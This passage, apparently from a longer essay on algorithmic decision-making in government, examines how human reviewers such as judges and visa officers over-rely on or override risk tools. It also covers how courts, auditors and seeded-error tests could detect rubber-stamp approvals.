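In Kentucky, judges received a risk score and a recommended bail decision for each defendant. Kazim and Tomlinson summarise a study by the economist Alex Albright, who found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation and set harsher terms for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

Albright gives two reasons for the gap. Judges in counties with more white residents were more likely to follow the new recommendations, so part of the gap would exist even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Individual judges also departed from the recommendation more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. This is biased override, and giving judges more independence from the tool would make it worse.

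According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Virginia judges departed from a sentencing tool's advice in ways that led to longer sentences for Black defendants. The judges were more lenient in connection with age, marital status and employment, some of which might be legitimate reasons for mercy. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the county's tool less for Black families in a way that would add to existing disparities. A 2024 review of 21 studies also found little evidence that risk tools affect racial groups differently overall, though few of the studies were of high quality.

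Victoria Angelova and colleagues compared the bail decisions of 62 judges with an algorithm's recommendations. All the judges were equally free to override the algorithm, but only a minority made better predictions by doing so. These judges seemed to make good use of facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although this was a poor predictor of misconduct.

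### Does human oversight make bad tools respectable?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) uses such evidence to assess 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, some insisted on human discretion, and the most demanding required oversight to be "meaningful". Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies ask.

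The third group usually calls for reviewers to be able to override the tool, understand it, and consider other relevant factors. Green responds that people often override the tool in the wrong cases, and that explanations can make them trust bad advice more. Green adds that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine, and that a risk score makes people pay more attention to risk even when they don't follow the score. In London, police officers using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct about three times as often as they were.

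According to Green, requiring oversight is therefore harmful as well as ineffective. It reassures the public that a flawed tool is safe, so agencies adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to improve or abandon. It also means that if the wedding guest complains, the managers who bought the software and set a target of 75 decisions a day can blame the officer who signed.

Green would require an agency to justify in writing any algorithm it plans to use for important decisions, and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not start using the algorithm without approval.

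One reply is that Green's evidence is mixed, since the hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected many errors and the Wisconsin commissioners spared people unnecessary bail that would have resulted from following the tool. Green could accept these examples. They show that oversight sometimes works, so an agency should find out whether its own does.

A better reply is that an officer with discretion is there to hear reasons that nobody foresaw, as well as to make predictions. Most of the studies test whether people predict better with a tool than without one. Green suggests that if an algorithm ignores relevant criteria, the agency should add them or stop using the algorithm. That works for travel history but not for the agent's confession, which someone has to read even if officers are, on average, worse than the software at predicting who will overstay.

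This reply justifies the officer's role in law, but it does not justify relying on the officer who has 20 seconds per file. Green is right that adding such a person protects nobody. An agency that relies on human review to justify a tool should have evidence that its reviewers can do the job.

### Turning automation bias into a legal argument

No court reviews decisions for "automation bias" as such. Kazim and Tomlinson identify existing grounds that could cover it, although when they wrote in 2023 the courts had not yet applied them in this way:

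- An officer who looks only at the score may fail to take account of relevant considerations, such as the confession.
- An officer who uses a score for a decision it was not meant to support may take account of an irrelevant consideration, or make an error of fact.
- Following the tool without reflection could amount to fettering, for which they cite *Lavender*.
- Relying on the tool instead of learning the facts may breach the *Tameside* duty to inquire.

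If the refusal letter overlooks the confession, the guest can argue that the officer ignored something relevant, and the court need not decide whether software was the cause. If the guest instead argues that officers have come to depend on the risk ratings, the court has to examine how the officers work. Evidence for that is hard to obtain, partly because the agency may not collect or publish detailed data on its decisions.

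The Canadian Chinook cases fit this division. Khosravi won by showing that the officer had overlooked the hotel plan. Mehrara argued that the tool had fettered the officer's discretion, which the court rejected as speculation.

These grounds apply to over-reliance. If an officer rejects favourable recommendations mainly for applicants of one race, the legal problem is discrimination. An officer who agrees with the tool every time breaks no rule if the agreement is justified each time.

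### Officers with 75 files a day

None of these studies observed experienced officials working through a heavy caseload with a current language model. Participants in the Dutch experiments made a few imaginary decisions about teachers. The American field studies examined simple scores, most produced by older statistical methods. The Allegheny County data end in 2017. None of those tools could read an applicant's letter or draft a refusal.

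Over-reliance is likely to be greater in a busy visa office. In the research that Kazim and Tomlinson review, automation bias grows when people have several tasks at once, when the task is complex, or when the machine's output is hard to check. Under such pressure, people may rely on a system even if they don't trust it much. People can also become careless when they have too little to do, which might affect an officer whose only job is to approve drafts. People, including pilots, tend to trust automation that is usually right.

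Experience is a reason to expect the opposite, because an officer who has read thousands of files may notice an odd summary that a volunteer in an experiment would accept.

That advantage may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether hotline workers who start after a tool is introduced will catch its mistakes as well as those who learned the job without it. An office would have to test its newer staff separately to find out.

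## Can anyone detect a rubber stamp?

Suppose the wedding guest suspects that the officer clicked "refuse" without opening her file. The officer knows whether this is true, and the visa office may hold data that would show it, but the guest has only the letter. If she sues, she has to prove that the officer didn't open the file, and several long-standing rules make this harder.

### What courts assume

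American judges start from the presumption of regularity. Kranz (2025) explains in *When Government Gets It Right* that courts ordinarily trust an agency's account of how and why it made a decision and what material it used. *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity* (2022) calls the presumption "elastic". Courts have stretched it to cover everything from the completeness of the record to an official's authority to act, and they rarely explain how they use it. Canadian courts presume that an officer considered all the evidence, even when the officer used Chinook. In Australia, the applicant has to prove with clear evidence that the officer did not consider all of it.

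Courts are also reluctant to let people question officials about how they reached a decision. In 1936 the Kansas City stockyard firms won the right to argue that the Secretary of Agriculture had not considered their evidence. After years of further litigation over their rates, they questioned the Secretary in court about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court held that he "should never have been subjected to this examination". Nobody may question a judge about how he reached a judgment, and the court thought administrators deserved the same respect. The Secretary still had a duty to consider the evidence, but the firms could not normally ask him whether he had.

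There are good practical reasons for these rules. An officer who decides 75 files a day could not do her job if every refused applicant could question her in court. The Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for ‘deference doctrine’* (2025) reports that Andrew Mergen, who spent three decades at the US Justice Department, sees an urgent need to protect the presumption.

But the comparison with judges suits some officials better than others. The Secretary in *Morgan* had worked through an enormous record and discussed it with the examiner who heard the evidence. An officer who approves a recommendation every 20 seconds is doing nothing like a judge's work. Kranz proposes that courts apply the presumption only when a decision has the features of well-functioning government, so a visa office would not receive it automatically.

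The court also sees only the record that was before the decision-maker. If Canadian officers grow more suspicious of the visitor visa files that the software doesn't approve, as Daly warns they might, nothing in an applicant's file would show it. And because the court reviews one refusal at a time, it can't see whether the same officer also approved the previous 400 recommendations.

### When courts look further

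The main American exceptions come from a dispute over a motorway through Overton Park in Memphis. The Secretary of Transportation had approved the route, although the law allowed this only if there was no feasible and prudent alternative. He made no written findings, and the lower courts relied on sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit.

In *Overton Park* (1971), the US Supreme Court gave the Secretary's decision a presumption of regularity, but held that this did not shield it from "a thorough, probing, in-depth review". It sent the case back for review on the full record. If that record did not explain the decision, the trial court could make the officials testify. But if officials had made findings at the time of the decision, a challenger would need "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" to question the officials.

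Drafting software makes this distinction awkward. An official who gives no reasons may have to testify, but one who signs a machine-written draft without reading it is much better protected, because the draft provides findings made at the time of the decision.

American judges have recently become less trusting. By March 2026, the legal website Just Security had identified 90 cases in which courts expressed distrust of the federal government's factual statements. Just Security also quotes the census case, in which Chief Justice Roberts wrote that judges need not "exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free" and Justice Thomas complained that the majority had paid only lip service to the presumption of regularity. But courts have mostly expressed such distrust in politically charged cases with well-funded challengers.

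According to Sales, English courts usually refuse to order disclosure to test an authority's evidence unless something already suggests that the evidence is inaccurate. A claimant who has not seen the documents will find it hard to show this.

### Eleven minutes for 130 pages

Australian courts have sometimes identified a rubber-stamp approval without questioning the person who gave it. Frederick Chetcuti, who had lived in Australia since he was two, served 24 years in prison for murdering his wife. In March 2017 the immigration minister cancelled his visa. The minister later agreed that a court should quash the cancellation, but prepared to replace it immediately with a new decision.

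The Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019) reconstructs the morning of 14 August 2017. At 9.16, staff reported that the papers were on the minister's desk. At 10.14, his office learned that the court had quashed the old decision. At 10.25, he signed a new cancellation and adopted reasons his department had drafted. The papers ran to about 130 pages, and the trial judge noted that reading 46 of them had taken over 20 minutes.

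The minister accepted that 11 minutes would have been too short, but argued that he could have started reading at 9.16. Two of the three appeal judges found that he had probably started after 10.14, and the court quashed the cancellation. The minister had signed a statement that he had considered all the information Chetcuti had provided about the possible cancellation. Chetcuti had provided none, because nobody had told him that the minister was considering a new decision. The judges thought the minister would probably have noticed the mistake if he had read the papers properly. They also held it against him that he had not called as a witness the liaison officer in his office, who could probably have said when he started reading.

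In an earlier case, *Carrascalao*, the same court had ruled against a minister who spent at most 30 minutes on one brief and 13 on another, each with more than 300 pages of attachments.

A record of the time spent can also protect a decision. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Po’oi v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2025), a later minister had cancelled Victoria Po'oi's visa after receiving a 414-page brief. He noted on the decision that he had spent 1 hour and 40 minutes on it, and he adopted the department's draft reasons. That is about 14 seconds per page, compared with 5 in *Chetcuti*.

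Po'oi lost. Justice McElwaine said that comparing reading times led down "the dangerous pathway of merits review", because the court would have to make assumptions about how fast the minister read and which pages mattered. The statute did not list what the minister had to consider, and he could rely on his department to sift the material. A departmental officer also testified that the minister had been meticulous that weekend and had asked for a transcript of an audio file in another person's brief.

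The time an official spent on a decision is therefore strong evidence of a rubber stamp only when it is absurdly short for what the official had to read. In *Chetcuti*, the minister's lawyers did not argue that he could rely on a summary. A visa office with summarising software would certainly argue this, and three minutes is plenty of time to read a half-page summary. The applicant would then have to show that the summary left out something material.

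### What better drafting would hide

Other signs have exposed empty approval, or at least raised suspicion of it. Some of them would disappear if agencies bought better drafting software.

| Sign | Example | Would better drafting hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Very little time per file | The student terminations | No, but a summary gives the agency an excuse |
| Text copied from the tool | The humanities grants | Mostly, because software can reword it |
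| Identical reasons | Boilerplate in the Chinook cases | Yes |
| A false stock statement | *Chetcuti* | Yes, if the software checks it against the file |
| Testimony that contradicts documents | The humanities grants | No |

An applicant could spot boilerplate in a letter she already had. If better drafting removed the boilerplate, the remaining signs of a rubber stamp would mostly be in computer logs and internal emails, which the agency holds.

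### Why an override rate proves little

An agency accused of rubber-stamping may reply that its officers regularly reject the tool's advice. Suppose they override it in 20 of 1,000 files. Whether this is evidence of careful review depends on how often the tool was wrong.

| Wrong recommendations | Most that officers could have caught | Fewest they could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 (100%) | 0 |
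| 100 | 20 (20%) | 80 |
| 200 | 20 (10%) | 180 |

If a tool is wrong in 20 of 1,000 files and officers override it 20 times, they may have caught every error, or they may have caught none and rejected 20 good recommendations. A minimum override rate would also be a bad target, because officers could meet it by rejecting a few recommendations at random.

The override rate is more useful when the agency also knows how often its tool is wrong. If the tool is wrong in 100 files and officers override it in 20, at least 80 mistakes went uncorrected. To learn the error rate, someone has to check a random sample that includes files where the officer agreed with the tool. The Home Office's checks on its streaming tool concentrated on overrides, so they were likely to miss mistakes that the software and the officer both made.

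Comparing officers also helps. Suppose an office assigns files at random, and over a year one officer overrides 10% of recommendations while another overrides none. They may have different views about whom to trust, but someone should find out why they differ. Kazim and Tomlinson think automation bias is more likely to show up in patterns like this than in an official's admission.

### Planting errors

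A more direct test is to mix seeded test cases into officers' ordinary work. These are files with a recommendation that is deliberately wrong. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into baggage X-rays.

Suppose the visa office plants 50 errors and its officers catch 12, or 24%. Because 50 files is a small sample, the 95% interval is wide, from about 14% to 37%. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.) Even at the top of that range, officers would miss more than 60% of errors like these. If the office planted 200 errors and officers caught 48, the rate would be the same but the interval would narrow to about 19% to 30%.

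These figures are better evidence about the office than about any one officer. If ten officers each received five of the 50 files, an officer who normally catches 24% of errors would still miss all five about a quarter of the time, so it would be unfair to discipline anyone on that evidence.

The office should also include files with correct recommendations, because an officer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. The errors should resemble the tool's real ones, so mistakes from earlier audits would work better than obvious ones. Catching a refusal letter addressed to the wrong country proves little, because anyone would notice it.

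Discretion means two careful officers may lawfully reach different results on the same file, so the test should, where possible, measure attention to the evidence rather than the result. The testers could take a file like the guest's and remove the agent's confession from the summary, but leave the letter itself among the documents. An officer who considers the letter passes even if they still refuse the visa, while one who grants the visa without opening the letter fails. If software drafts the reasons, the testers can't rely on the wording, so they would have to check whether the officer opened the letter, or ask about it straight afterwards.

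### Measuring the tool's influence

A seeded test shows whether officers notice errors, but not how much the tool sways them in ordinary cases. Other designs can measure this.

The office could make officers record a provisional decision before the software shows its recommendation. Suppose officers provisionally grant 100 visas, the tool recommends refusing 40 of those applicants, and the officers switch to refusal in 30 cases. An independent panel could examine those 30 files and judge whether the officers were right to switch. The provisional decision would also be useful in court, because it shows what the officer thought before seeing the recommendation. But this step would take up much of the time that the tool was meant to save, and a hurried officer might enter "refuse" every time as a placeholder. It also doesn't work well when the tool produces summaries, since the officer would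 have to read the whole file first.

The Wisconsin bail trial withheld the tool's output at random. Suppose a visa office did the same with a tool that recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, hiding the recommendation in half of the files. Officers refuse 475 of the 500 applicants whose recommendation they see, and 350 of the 500 whose recommendation is hidden. The recommendation has raised the refusal rate by 25 percentage points, from 70% to 95%. This doesn't establish which of the extra refusals were wrong, or which applicants would otherwise have got a visa. Equal rates wouldn't prove that officers were careful either, because they might be skimming the files in both groups.

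In a blind second review, another officer decides the case from the original documents without seeing the tool's output or the first officer's decision. Officers disagree even without software, so the office needs a baseline rate of disagreement. If two unaided officers disagree on 10% of files, but an officer using the tool disagrees with a blind reviewer on 25% of similar files, the tool is a likely cause of the difference. Blind review also lets the office estimate how often its tool is wrong, which it can't do from the override rate, and reopen any refusal that looks mistaken.

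### Costs, fairness and officers who spot the tests

Reviewing 300 files blind, at half an hour each, takes 150 hours, or about a month of one person's time. That seems manageable for an office that refuses 10,000 people a year on a tool's advice. Deciding 50 seeded files at three minutes each would take officers two and a half hours, though preparing realistic files would take much longer.

An office should not plant a wrong refusal in a live application and let the result stand. If the officer missed the error, the applicant would lose a visa because of a test. The office could instead use altered copies of closed files, with protection for the personal data, or hold each test decision until a supervisor has corrected it. Randomly withholding the tool is easier to defend, because applicants in the group without it still get an ordinary decision from an officer, though some may wait longer.

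Officers may learn to recognise the tests. An invented applicant may have no travel records in other databases, or the tests may always arrive in the first week of the month, and colleagues tell each other what they notice. The office would then be measuring how well its staff spot tests. Planting too many errors causes a similar problem, because officers will probably look harder if one file in ten contains an error than if one in a hundred does.

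Telling officers that tests exist, without saying which files are tests, is fairer and may make them more careful with every file. The office can then use the results to examine working conditions. If officers catch 24% of errors with three minutes per file, the office could repeat the test with ten minutes and see whether the rate improves.

An agency has a reason not to run any of these tests. A report showing that officers missed 38 of 50 errors would help a claimant's lawyer, and in England the duty of candour could require the agency to reveal it. The agency can avoid that risk by never testing its officers, so somebody outside the agency probably has to require the tests or run them.

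### What courts could do

A court can demand information, though it can't easily run an experiment on visa officers. Sales suggests that in challenges to automated systems, the duty of candour should apply before a claim begins, because claimants need to know how the system works even to get permission to sue. He also suggests that judges be more willing to extend the three-month time limit, admit expert evidence, and bring together cases that involve the same system, perhaps by choosing a few as pilots.

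His most useful proposal concerns the burden of proof. Where there are signs of a systemic problem, the court could require the authority to explain how the system operates and what results it produces in cases beyond the claimant's own, since the authority has information that the claimant lacks. The judges in *Chetcuti* applied the same logic on a small scale when they drew an inference from the liaison officer's absence. An office with good test results could meet this burden fairly easily.

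Challenging a whole system is difficult in England. In *R (A)*, the UK Supreme Court held that a court reviewing a policy, rather than an individual decision, should ask whether officials can operate it lawfully, or whether it will clearly lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. The court did not want judges using statistics to decide how much risk of unfairness is too much. Officers who are free to override a tool can, in principle, use it lawfully. A 24% catch rate might therefore not be enough to strike down the visa office's policy, though the guest could still cite that rate to argue that nobody had considered her own file.

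The judge in the New York detention case relied on statistics, but release figures are better evidence of an unlawful practice than of how carefully each officer read a file.

If a claimant won, hundreds of earlier refusals might be unlawful too. Sales thinks courts may need to design orders that give the authority time to fix an otherwise effective system rather than scrap it.

### Auditors, ombudsmen and an expert commission

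Auditors and inspectors don't have to wait for someone to sue. They can sample files from people who never complained, including those who got their visas, and watch officers at work, as Bolt did. An auditor could also insist on choosing the seeded files, so the agency couldn't pick easy ones. But auditors and inspectors usually can't quash a decision.

Ombudsmen can investigate a fault that affected many people and recommend redress, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman did for the 964 Australians whose payments the software had cancelled. But many of their investigations start with a complaint, and an asylum seeker can't complain about a summary she doesn't know exists. The Home Office's own checks on a small share of those summaries test the software but not whether caseworkers notice its mistakes.

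Sales has also raised the idea of an algorithm commission, an expert body with the technical knowledge to examine code. Courts could refer possible systemic problems to it. Daly likewise discusses a specialised watchdog. A commission could work out from the code how the guest came to score 82, but not whether anyone read the agent's letter. It would therefore need power to enter the visa office and test the officers as well as the software. The most workable arrangement is probably for such a body, or an existing auditor, to run the tests and for courts to use the results.

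### The logs each would need

None of this is possible if the office keeps only the final letter.

| Who is checking | What the office should have kept |
|---|---|
| A court reviewing one refusal | The output the officer saw, any triage label, the software's draft and the signed version, and which documents the officer opened and when |
| A court hearing a systemic challenge | The same data for similar cases, override and error rates, and all test results |
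| An auditor | A full list of files, including those where officers agreed with the tool, with the officer for each and how the office assigned them |
| An ombudsman | The software version used in each case, and a way to find everyone affected by the same fault |
| An expert commission | The inputs, settings and software version needed to run a case again, and a history of changes |

The office would have to keep these logs for at least as long as people can bring claims, unlike the Canadian department that deleted Chinook's output daily. In *Mehrara*, the Federal Court quoted an appeal judge's warning that when an official improperly withholds documents, "the spectre of immunization of decision-making arises". Routine deletion can leave the applicant in much the same position.

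Courts could use such logs without the kind of questioning that *Morgan* forbids, because they record an officer's actions, not thoughts. For the same reason, they can prove inattention more easily than attention. If the summary omitted the agent's confession and the log shows that the officer never opened the letter, the wedding guest has strong evidence that nobody considered her main argument. If the log shows that the letter was open for four minutes, the officer may or may not have been reading it.
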